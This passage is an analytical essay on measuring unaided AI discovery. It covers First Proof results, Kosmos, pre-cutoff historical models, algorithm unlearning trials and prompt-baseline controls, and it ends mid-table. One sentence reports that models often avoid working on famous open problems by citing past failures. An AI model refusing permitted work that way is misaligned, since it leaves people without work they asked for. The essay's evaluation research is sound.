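Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the best public models solved two of First Proof's ten problems in the organisers' own trials, and outside groups with elaborate scaffolds solved only one more. Google and OpenAI together appeared to solve eight. The companies may have had better models or better scaffolds, or mathematicians may have helped more than anyone disclosed. The rules forbade human mathematical input, but the organisers had no way to enforce them. Scientific American reported that some outside entries seemed to come from week-long conversations with a model.

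Google's account is more detailed. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, say they pasted in the problems unchanged and did not intervene in any way while Aletheia produced its solutions. They ran two versions of Aletheia. For each of six problems, most of the experts they consulted judged that at least one version had solved it, though the vote on one of the six was five to two.

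Counting the disputed solution as correct, one version solved four of the six problems by itself and the other solved five. The team chose the preferred solution to each problem and concedes that this drew on its own expertise.

OpenAI's process involved more people. Besides the retries and selection described earlier, its staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented on them. The model was also still in training. OpenAI says the model could solve two of the problems at first and at least three more as training continued. A single score for the model therefore combines results from several versions that received different amounts of help.

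Google emailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the official answers came out, and OpenAI posted its own one minute after. The timing rules out copying from those answers, but it doesn't show whether humans helped during the preceding week.

#### Running the systems themselves

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure for the second batch, in which the organisers decided to run every system themselves. Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI only through a service that kept no record of the conversation, and they agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. In trials under those conditions, public models solved none of the ten problems chosen. Two other candidate problems were dropped because the models showed that the answers followed quickly from published work.

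Each contributor also wrote a statement in advance describing the strategy of the human proof, what was new in it and how hard it had been to find. Referees can use this statement to compare an AI's proof with the original without relying on the contributor's later memory.

The organisers accepted only public models, or scaffolds built on them, and could read all the scaffolds' code. They started each system on a fresh cloud machine, gave it the ten problems and allowed it 24 hours with no further interaction. Thirty mathematicians refereed 39 anonymous solutions, with two or three assigned to each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best single system, ProofCouncil, passed on six. ProofCouncil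 is an academic scaffold in which several models check and improve ChatGPT's answers.

The figure of seven combines results from four systems, so it overstates what a user of any one of them could expect. It is still a better measure than the eight from February, because nobody could send a helpful message during a run or choose the best of several outputs afterwards.

#### Problem 2: an unpublished theorem with a published proof

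Withholding an answer leaves the ideas behind it available, as the second problem in that batch shows. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently solved a famous question about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. He had worked on it on and off for about four years. For First Proof he wrote a variant that used a different class of maps, so that no system could simply quote his theorem.

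He wrote in advance that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that one who didn't might work for years. Three of the four systems passed, and all three followed his published proof, as he had suggested. One adapted parts of it line by line, and two reused his labels for the parts of the figure, T, B, D and H. Two of the three solutions didn't cite his paper.

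Those labels are strong evidence that the argument came from the paper, because a system could plausibly reinvent the idea of comparing two trapezoids but would be unlikely to choose the same four letters. They don't show whether the system remembered the paper from training or opened it during the run, since the systems could download papers. The systems also did more than recall the argument, because they had to recognise that the paper was relevant and translate its argument to the new setting. Schwartz had listed this as one of the two ways to solve the problem, and had said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

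Other solutions look much more like independent work. On the fifth problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, one system found a correct proof by a route that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. On the third, a question about weighted coin tosses, the contributors considered their main idea to be a link to a well-known conjecture in combinatorics. Because ProofCouncil never made that link, it could hardly have been copying their solution, yet it proved a family of cases that appears to be new.

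Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature and weren't necessarily harder. If she is right, a system's score depends partly on how many of the ten problems are close to published work. Reporting that distance for each problem would make the scores easier to interpret.

#### Nine out of ten by October

The third batch followed in October 2026, with problems whose human proofs ran up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, answered nine of the ten problems correctly. GPT-6 Astra alone, given one attempt at each problem, answered seven correctly, for a total of $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. The organisers again ran all the systems themselves, with no human input.

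| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | the entrants | the organisers | the organisers |
| Time allowed | about a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Best single entry | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solved by any system | about 8 | 7 | 10 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, warns against pooling the second and third batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. In the third batch, a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank submission scored zero. This scoring seems to have influenced Siege, a scaffold from Anthropic. It submitted nothing on five problems and answered three correctly.

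Even so, current systems can prove many lemmas whose proofs they have never seen. Their citations have improved less. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Citations matter here because they make it much easier to tell how much the system added to its sources.

### Kosmos and findings from data

Outside mathematics, an AI asked to reproduce a withheld result is usually given data to work from. Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers. Mitchener and colleagues introduced it in *Kosmos* (2025) and presented seven of its findings. Three of these reproduced results from manuscripts that were unpublished or available only as preprints, and Kosmos did not open those manuscripts during its runs. In one of the three, it analysed measurements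 of chilled mouse brains and concluded, as human researchers had, that the main change was in the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

The run-time condition covers live search, but it doesn't rule out that a manuscript already online as a preprint was in the training data, so the unpublished manuscripts are the stronger cases. All three runs also started with a great deal of human work, because people had already decided what to measure and collected the data. A well-designed experiment can leave very few plausible conclusions. Testers could check for this by giving the same data to an analyst who doesn't know the result, or by adding several unrelated datasets and leaving the system to work out which one matters.

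The seven findings were selected, so they also can't show how often Kosmos succeeds. Scientists who checked a sample of statements from its reports judged about 79% accurate, so a reader who didn't already know the answer would have had to tell the reproduced finding apart from some wrong ones.

### What withholding cannot fix

Suitable problems are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might pose and solve only a few a year, and each one needs a finished proof that its author is willing to hold back. A batch of ten problems is large enough to show a difference between nine successes and none, but too small to show a difference between six and seven.

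Each problem can also be used only once, because First Proof publishes everything at the end of a batch so that others can check the grading, and the next generation of models can then train on the answers. Private problems would stay usable longer, but outsiders would have to trust whoever held them. Epoch AI kept several hundred problems private for its FrontierMath benchmark, and OpenAI, which funded it, has access to some of the problems and solutions.

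People who set a problem knowing its answer have already done part of the research. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that picking the right lemma out of a long paper takes considerable effort, and a system that is given the lemma doesn't have to look for it. The system can also infer that a reasonably short proof exists. The organisers say they test only the last stage of research, after somebody has found the question and the framework.

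Withheld results also can't settle an argument about a discovery that is already public, such as the Navier–Stokes proof. A good score on fresh lemmas makes it more believable that a system contributed a lot to such a proof, but it doesn't measure what people added.

First Proof could measure that for its own problems, because its contributors' advance statements can serve as hints. Before releasing the next batch in January 2027, the organisers could run each system several times with the problem alone and several times with one sentence from the contributor's statement added. For the coin-toss problem, that sentence would have named the conjecture that ProofCouncil missed. The extra runs would be cheap for a single model like GPT-6 Astra, at about $4 per problem, but refereeing the extra proofs would take far more of the mathematicians' time.

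## Can a model be made ignorant of the answer?

First Proof keeps its answers secret, which works only for the few results whose authors are willing to delay publication. The alternative is to take a published result and find a model that doesn't know it. Researchers have tried this by training models only on text from before a cutoff date, and by training a finished model to forget the result.

Changing the names in a problem does not always stop a model from recognising the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to say which of two rival explanations counted as a reinterpretation. Three of the five cases came from the history of science and two were invented. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with the names replaced, which is no better than guessing. But it still got relativity right every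 time, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the letters stand for.

### Results published after the cutoff

The simplest date limit is a model's own knowledge cutoff. Testers can pick any result published after it, turn off web search and ask the model to derive the result, so nobody has to hold back a paper.

The stated cutoff may be wrong, though. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's knowledge can end at a different date from the one its developer reports. Results also circulate in talks and drafts before they are published.

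Testing a model on results from both sides of its training cutoff would help separate memory from reasoning. Suppose it derives 60% of a set of results from the six months before the cutoff, and 20% of equally hard ones from the six months after. Memory probably explains most of the 40-point gap, and 20% is a fair estimate of what the model can work out. If the success rate drops a few months after the stated cutoff, the real cutoff is probably later than stated.

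Finance researchers have a similar problem, because a model appears to forecast well when its training data already includes the outcomes. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate training cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. The largest has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small for deriving research results. A series of much larger models could show the earliest cutoff year at which a model can make a given discovery.

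### Models trained only on old text

If a model's training data stops a century ago, testers can use discoveries whose importance nobody disputes, but they have to train the model themselves on whatever text survives. Luo and colleagues built one such model, TypewriterLM, and compared it with four others. The table gives each model's size and the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | School science | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
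|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-1900 | to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| talkie | to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 53.3 | 0.9 |

The science questions are multiple choice, so guessing would score about 25%. For the questions about events, a model had to give a correct detail that wasn't in the question. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign of leakage.

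These models are weak. Talkie, the strongest, does about as well on a test of common sense as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model an eighth of its size. One reason is a shortage of text. TypewriterLM's builders found 54 billion tokens and talkie's found 260 billion, while developers now train ordinary models on many trillions. An earlier prototype, GPT-1914, was trained on only 26.5 billion tokens of books. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) puts GPT-1914's training cost at $1,440.

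Much of the text is also badly scanned. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found in *Introducing talkie* that models trained on machine-read pages reached 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computing on human transcriptions of those pages. Some simple cleaning of the machine-read text raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

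#### How later text gets in

Talkie's output includes some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although its training text was meant to stop at the end of 1930. Later facts can enter through misdated documents and through the modern introductions and footnotes that old books often have. Modern AI systems read damaged pages more accurately than older scanning software, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts.

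TypewriterLM can describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to journals in the training data. Their main source had dated each volume by the year its journal began, so a journal founded before 1913 could add volumes published decades later.

Teaching a historical model to hold a conversation is another source of leakage, because the usual training examples are modern. Talkie's builders used Claude models to grade its answers and to chat with it, and after this training an earlier version spoke in listicles. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, accepting a training answer only if its words came from a pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

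They also measured how much each event surprises a model, in bits per byte of the description:

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\ln P(\text{description})}{\ln 2\times\text{length in bytes}},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text. The historical models' surprise rises around their cutoffs, while a modern model's stays roughly flat. This is good evidence that most later text is missing, but an average over hundreds of events won't reveal one stray volume.

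The low leakage figures in the table are less reassuring than they look, because a model with poor recall of its own period will also have poor recall of leaked text. Leakage as a share of recall of earlier events is about 3% for TypewriterLM and under 2% for talkie, so talkie's higher raw figure doesn't mean that its corpus is more contaminated. Both figures are based on fewer than ten events. Average leakage hardly matters for a discovery test, because a single physics journal from 1920 could spoil a test on general relativity. Testers should therefore search the corpus for the particular theory being tested.

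### Could such a model reach general relativity?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a test of general intelligence in AI. Researchers would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The closest attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes the results. Hla told the model about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which suggests that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light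 quanta. Mostly it failed, producing physics that sounded plausible for the period but showed little understanding.

Even the near miss is hard to credit fully to the model. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900, which seems to be Hla's model, learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern language model had written freely, so it could have picked up some twentieth-century physics from them. The elevator thought experiment was also a very large hint, because general relativity grew out of it.

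Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that the hint contains the hardest part. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but couldn't come up with the assumptions, because there were too few observations to generalise from. Coming up with them, in his view, would take a model with some simulated experience of the physical world. The historical models can't settle this, because they are probably too weak to do the derivation either. A strong model could attempt the problem with the observations alone, with the elevator thought experiment added, and with Einstein's assumptions stated. If it succeeded only in the last case, that would support Zahavy's view.

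The 1911 cutoff also comes after some of the work that the result builds on. Einstein had published the idea behind the elevator in 1907, and Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry in 1908. A complete library from 1911 would contain both. But they wrote in German, and TypewriterLM's corpus is in English, with scientific papers from the Royal Society making up only 0.13% of it. A model trained on that corpus could easily lack work that every theoretical physicist of the time had read.

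Before blaming a model's failure on lack of creativity, testers need to know whether any model of that size could do the physics. Talkie's control is a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on web text. If the twin can't reconstruct general relativity after training on text about it, testers can't conclude anything about discovery from talkie's failure. The prompt should also be in the language of the period. When Luo and colleagues rewrote common-sense questions in older English, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and GPT-2 XL's fell from 48% to 41%.

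Levine and colleagues suggest testing talkie on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, but so far they report only a programming test. Talkie's training text included nothing about digital computers, so they gave it a few short Python programs as examples and allowed it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few very simple ones. For one problem, it was given a function that shifts each letter of a message five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the function that reverses the shift by changing a plus sign to a minus. The change is small, but talkie can't have memorised it from a programming manual.

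Another approach is to invent the physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes artificial worlds with hidden laws that couldn't have appeared in a model's training data. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues did something similar with Newton's law of gravity. They gave an orbital-mechanics model several simulated planetary systems, and it produced a different wrong law for each. An invented world avoids the problem of old books, but the people who design it still decide which observations matter.

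### Yang's proposal: forget one result

A date limit removes everything after a certain day. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes removing a single result from a modern model and leaving the rest. Researchers developed this kind of "unlearning" mainly to delete private, copyrighted or dangerous material. Yang's test has six steps:

1. Choose a result $T$, such as a theorem or an algorithm.
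2. Work out its forget-closure, $\mathcal{F}(T)$. This contains every statement and proof of $T$, paraphrases, the supporting lemmas, other formulations with the same answer, and chains of reasoning that lead to $T$ indirectly.
3. Remove all of it from the model. One method is to adjust the parameters so that the model gets worse at predicting those texts.
4. Audit for leakage. Testers question the model about the removed material, look for traces of it in the model's internal activity, and try to bring it back with hints or a little retraining. They also check that unrelated abilities have survived.
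5. Give the model permitted axioms and tools, and ask it to derive $T$.
6. Check the answer with a proof assistant such as Lean, or with hidden tests if it is a program.

One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, or KMP, which finds a pattern in a text. When a simple search fails partway through a match, it moves forward one letter and starts again. KMP uses the letters it has already matched to avoid starting over. If the pattern is ABABC and KMP has matched ABAB when the next letter is wrong, the last two letters, AB, could begin a new match, so it continues from the pattern's third letter. For a text of $n$ letters and a pattern of $m$, KMP takes about $n+m$ steps, while the simple search can take about $n\times m$.

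Yang's position paper contains no experiments and leaves the boundary of the forget-closure unclear. Taken literally, removing every chain of reasoning that leads to $T$ would remove every possible derivation, so a success would only prove that the removal was incomplete. Yang suggests, for example, that the model might rediscover KMP by "reasoning about prefix functions", but a prefix function is the table of overlaps that makes KMP work, so it should count as one of the supporting lemmas to be removed.

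A more workable rule would be to remove only what people learned from $T$ or after it. For KMP, the model would keep what programmers knew before about 1970 and lose the prefix function. Someone would still have to study the history of each result to decide what to remove.

Yang treats a failure as evidence that the model depends on stored fragments. That follows only if removing the answer removed nothing else. A mathematician who forgot induction would also fail to prove many theorems, but that wouldn't show that mathematicians only recite proofs.

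### A trial with 20 algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned Yang's idea into an experiment. They took three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and made each forget 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. First they trained the model to answer questions about the algorithm with replies such as "I don't know". Then they used reinforcement learning, with another AI rewarding answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm.

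Next they set a programming problem and a time limit designed to rule out slower methods. The model could run code, and after a failed submission it reviewed its own work and tried again, for up to 20 rounds. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each level of hint. These were the success rates for KMP, in percent:

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
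|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 100 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 94 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 89 | 0 | 3 | 86 |

Without hints, no model recovered KMP or eight of the other algorithms. Most of those nine are fairly hard, but one is a simple way to find the majority item in a list. Gemma's program for that problem passed all the hidden tests by sampling items, but the team rejected it because it could fail on other lists.

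Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning may not remove all the knowledge. Since any leftover knowledge would only help the model, they treat its success rate afterwards as a rough upper limit on what it could invent. That reasoning holds if unlearning does no other damage, but in some cases it clearly did. After Gemma unlearned how to reverse the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step used in data compression, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 46%. Its failure to recover that algorithm without hints is therefore very weak evidence about what an undamaged model could invent.

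A second experiment casts doubt on the upper limit even where general ability survived. The team blocked the models from writing the names of algorithms, without changing their parameters. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points. Qwen3-4B-Thinking went from 70% to zero on the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to cut a network in two. Training a model to avoid a subject could likewise make it fail at something it could otherwise work out.

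For other algorithms, unlearning seems to have removed too little. Gemma still showed knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, in about a quarter of the checks after unlearning. It then solved the Dijkstra problem in 88% of attempts, up from 52% before unlearning, but it would be odd to call this reinvention when some knowledge of the algorithm remained.

The model also retained Prim's algorithm, which has almost the same structure as Dijkstra's, so the team had not removed anything like Yang's full forget-closure. But retaining a similar algorithm doesn't always help. When the team removed Prim's algorithm and left Dijkstra's in place, the three models recovered Prim's in 0%, 0% and 3% of attempts.

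KMP is one of the more convincing cases. The models lost the algorithm completely, but Gemma could still write it almost as often as before when given detailed instructions, so it hadn't lost the ability to program. However, a detailed hint might also bring back a suppressed memory. Yang cites research by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which a little retraining or prompting could often restore forgotten material. Testers could check for this by giving Gemma equally detailed instructions for an algorithm they had just invented. If it followed those just as well, its success with KMP could be explained without assuming that it remembered the algorithm.

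All three models are small by current standards, so the failures are weak evidence about what the best models could invent. Training a new model with the algorithm left out of its data would be a cleaner experiment, but Zhao and colleagues say it would cost too much. They ran each unlearning procedure only once per model and algorithm, so another run might have left different traces of the algorithm.

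### Keeping an old model

The cleanest practical substitute is a preserved checkpoint, a copy of a model's parameters saved before the result existed. It needs no special training, and its other abilities are intact. It contains roughly what researchers knew at the time, including the literature in German. Testers would have to run it in the scaffold they want to test, with either a copy of the web from the same period or no web access.

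A checkpoint also avoids most arguments about cutoffs. If a developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the file on 1 March, anyone can later confirm that the file hasn't changed since, so it can't contain a proof that someone first wrote down in April. With an open-weight model, outsiders can keep their own copies instead of relying on the developer. The fingerprint can't rule out a private draft that reached the developer in February, so it wouldn't settle the dispute over Buckmaster's Codex sessions.

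The method requires planning, because a deleted model can't be tested later. Developers would have to keep checkpoints routinely, without knowing which future discoveries people will argue about. They would also need to record the sampling settings and tools, since the same checkpoint can perform quite differently with another setup.

If an old checkpoint reaches the result without human help, a newer and stronger model with the same tools could probably have done so too. Failure by the old checkpoint is much weaker evidence about the newer model, which may have improved a great deal. Testers can't settle the question by running the newer model on the same problem, because its training data may include the answer, but they can compare the two models on problems neither has seen. If the old model solves two out of ten and the new one solves nine, the old model's failure on the original result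 is a poor guide to what the new one would have done.

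## What should an unaided run be compared with?

After finding a model with no prior knowledge of the answer, testers still have to decide what to put in its prompt once they remove the human help. "Without human input" could mean an empty instruction or a carefully worded problem with one hint deleted. The same system could easily fail with the first and succeed with the second, so the choice of baseline can decide the result.

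The cycle double cover conjecture is a good example because OpenAI published the prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was given when it proved the conjecture in July 2026. A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected piece of the graph in two. Several mathematicians conjectured in the 1970s that every graph without a bridge has a list of loops, or cycles, that together use each edge exactly twice. The corners and edges of a cube form such a graph, and the outlines of its six faces use each edge twice because each edge borders two faces.

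### Five baselines for one theorem

To find out how much OpenAI's prompt contributed, testers could rerun the model with any of these instead:

1. An empty instruction, such as "find something interesting and prove it".
2. The words "cycle double cover conjecture".
3. The statement as mathematicians have published it.
4. A formal statement in Lean.
5. OpenAI's prompt with one element removed.

With the empty instruction, hardly any run would choose this conjecture, so the success rate would be close to zero even for a system that could prove it every time. Testers would have to count any result that experts considered equally valuable as a success. That makes sense for testing whether an AI can do research from start to finish, but it would show almost nothing about a particular hint.

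A problem's name lets the model draw on everything it remembers about the problem, including partial results and the problem's reputation. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that models often try to avoid working on a famous open problem by pointing to people's failed attempts. A model might therefore do better if the problem is stated in unfamiliar notation and without its name.

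When a company announces that its AI has solved an open problem, the problem's published statement seems the best default comparison for an unaided run. The statement existed before the run, and nobody disputes that people posed the question.

Even a formal statement depends on decisions made by whoever writes it. For this conjecture, they would have to decide whether two edges joining the same points count as a cycle, whether the graph can be in several pieces, and whether the system may disprove the statement instead of proving it. They can also misstate the conjecture. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple agent that proves theorems in Lean. The agent disproved several formal statements in a few lines, which showed that they did not express the intended conjectures. One of them omitted a necessary hypothesis from the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in the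 early 2000s.

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) measured how much difference a formal statement can make. The researchers invented 48 puzzles about 12 laboratories, some of which had accidentally reversed the direction of all their results. The model had to identify these laboratories by comparing those that had run the same experiment. In each puzzle, the best answer fitted 23 of 24 clues and the runner-up fitted 22. The table shows the percentage of puzzles in which each model found the best answer.

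| What the model received | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The clues as formal constraints | 96 | 90 |
| Laboratory reports in which the runner-up fits expected biology better | 27 | 65 |
| Reports in which neither answer fits biology better | 79 | 77 |
| The biology-favoured reports, with a request to formalise them | 44 | 88 |
| The same, with a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 92 | 85 |

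A tester who used the formal version as the unaided condition would conclude that Claude needs no help with these puzzles. With the biology-favoured reports as the baseline, Claude fails almost three times out of four. The formal version already specifies which reports to compare, and working that out was most of the difficulty for Claude. The added sentence doesn't say which laboratories to pair up, and a tester could mistake it for harmless background. Yet it raised Claude's success rate by 48 percentage points, while making no clear difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

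### Was "don't give up" a hint?

The natural way to measure the effect of one element of the original prompt is to remove it, and the obvious element to try here is the encouragement. OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* instructs the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem before thinking of giving up, and not to return with partial results or explanations of why the problem is hard. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the effort.

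By the definition used here, an order to keep working is human input but not a hint, because it contains no information about the solution and would suit any hard problem equally well. OpenAI also told the model to assume that "a complete affirmative proof exists", which nobody knew at the time. That instruction does contain information about the solution, because it meant the agents should not look for a counterexample. It gives only one bit, though, so a system without it could have split its effort evenly between proving and disproving, and needed at most twice as much effort in total.

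OpenAI also listed eleven kinds of approach for the agents to explore, among them "algebraic viewpoints" and "flow formulations". OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* uses both. It starts from an older theorem about flows, which allows every edge to be labelled with a string of three bits, not all zero, so that the labels cancel out at each point. It then gives each edge a pair of strings, chosen so that any string appears on either none or two of the edges at a point, and uses linear algebra to show that such a choice always exists. Edges that share a string then form cycles, and every edge lies in exactly two of them because it carries two strings.

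The list contained the right approach, but a graph theorist who didn't know the proof would probably have written much the same list. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, traces the main ideas to a paper from 1983. The prompt's checklist of likely errors, such as mistaking a route that repeats an edge for a cycle, more clearly came from someone who knows the subject, so an unaided run should leave it out.

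It is hard to tell from the original run whether the encouragement mattered. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model finished in just under an hour, well short of the eight-hour minimum. The instruction could still have stopped it from quitting after ten minutes. Bloom suspects that people tried the natural labelling, saw it fail and moved on, while the AI kept trying small variations. This plausibly explains why persistence helped, but the model might have persisted without being told to.

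Results from other experiments are mixed. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on six open Erdős problems with a limit of $150 per attempt. One attempt with detailed prompts, which included an instruction not to give up just because a problem is open, did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. But the detailed prompts also described the tools and set rules for disproofs, so the encouragement may explain only part of the difference.

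Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) isolated the effect of encouragement better. Seven models were given four kinds of writing task, and half of the prompts included an appeal to do well. AI judges who couldn't see the prompts preferred the encouraged version 77% of the time, excluding ties. The effect was much weaker for translation (62%) than for essays (84%), perhaps because a translator has less room to add material. Encouraged essays were also longer, and judges tended to prefer longer ones. A proof can't pass a checker by being longer, so the result is only modest evidence about mathematics.

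There is also some evidence against encouragement. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that adding general instructions such as "do not skip steps" was associated with lower scores in mathematics, possibly because automatic prompt-writers add them when a prompt is already doing badly. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes an AI agent that worked for eight hours on one problem from First Proof's first batch without progress, then found an elementary proof within 15 minutes of a coaching message that made it ask what kind of problem it was dealing with. The agent didn't need more persistence, but it did benefit from a question that would fit any stuck problem and that a script could therefore supply.

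Companies should at least report encouragement separately from advice. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that during an eleven-day run people "occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement". Agents can learn from a comment on priorities which part of a proof to work on next, which could help them far more than praise.

### A control prompt of the same length

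Deleting the encouragement also shortens the prompt, and a model may respond to the prompt's length or to the mere presence of detailed instructions. Testers can control for this with a prompt that replaces the encouragement with neutral text of about the same length.

Researchers in other areas already use neutral text as a control. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested whether misleading text can make a model misread a picture. Accuracy stayed close to 100% when the added paragraphs were neutral and fell sharply after a single persuasive one, so the length of the prompt did not cause the drop. The neutral text in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) was a reminder that only asked for a clear, properly formatted answer. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) used a long neutral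 prompt and five paraphrases of it, so that the result would not depend on one choice of words.

For the cycle double cover prompt, testers could compare four versions with everything else unchanged:

- the encouragement as OpenAI wrote it
- equally long instructions about formatting the proof
- equally long text about something irrelevant, such as the history of a library
- nothing in its place

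If the success rates were 60%, 30%, 30% and 30%, the content of the encouragement would have made the difference. If the formatting instructions also gave 60%, any long set of instructions would apparently work as well. If only the irrelevant text lowered the rate, it was probably distracting the model. Each version should be tested in several wordings, because results can depend on fine details of the prompt, as *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* warns.

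The assumption that a proof exists needs a different control, because it is a claim about the answer. Some runs could leave the question open ("the conjecture may be true or false"), and others could tell the model to assume that a counterexample exists. If the model found the proof even when told to assume a counterexample, the original assumption can't have mattered much.

### Keeping the effort equal

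Removing human help can also shorten the time a model spends working. An encouraged model might run for eight hours and succeed 40% of the time, while the same model without encouragement stops after 20 minutes and succeeds 5% of the time. If a script restarted the unaided model until it had also worked for eight hours, and it too reached 40%, the encouragement would have helped only by keeping the model working longer.

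Both comparisons are useful. Letting each model stop on its own measures the whole effect of encouragement, including the extra work, while making both use the same budget measures any effect beyond the extra work. For a hint about the mathematics, people usually want the equal-budget comparison. Problems arise when testers publish one comparison and readers mistake it for the other.

Runs with the same number of attempts can involve different amounts of work. Moalla and colleagues note that two well-known theorem-proving systems both report success "in one attempt", but one allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan within an attempt and the other allows 50 rounds of work. Token counts are also an unreliable measure of effort, because a token the model writes can cost 100 times as much as one it rereads from stored context. Moalla and colleagues compare costs in dollars instead, including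 the cost of failures.

How a run divides its budget also affects its success rate. On five Erdős problems, one long attempt by h1 had an 82.5% success rate at an average cost of $138, while groups of three separate attempts cost $202 to reach the same rate. A tester who compared one long aided session with three short unaided ones at the same total cost would therefore probably underestimate the unaided system.

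Tools and the stopping rule (whatever decides when a run ends) can affect the result more than many hints do. On 100 hard algebra problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 73 when Moalla and colleagues replaced the usual tools and prompt with their own, and 83 in h1, which sends the model back to work whenever the checker rejects a proof. None of these changes gave Claude any information about algebra. If a tester removed a hint and switched to a simpler scaffold at the same time, they could blame the missing hint for a 20-point drop caused entirely by the scaffold.

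### Why removing one input at a time misleads

Even a perfectly controlled ablation can give a strange answer when two inputs work together. Suppose that a person frames a problem and also gives a hint, and that testers measure these success rates per run:

| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| No framing | 0 | 0.1 |
| Framing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

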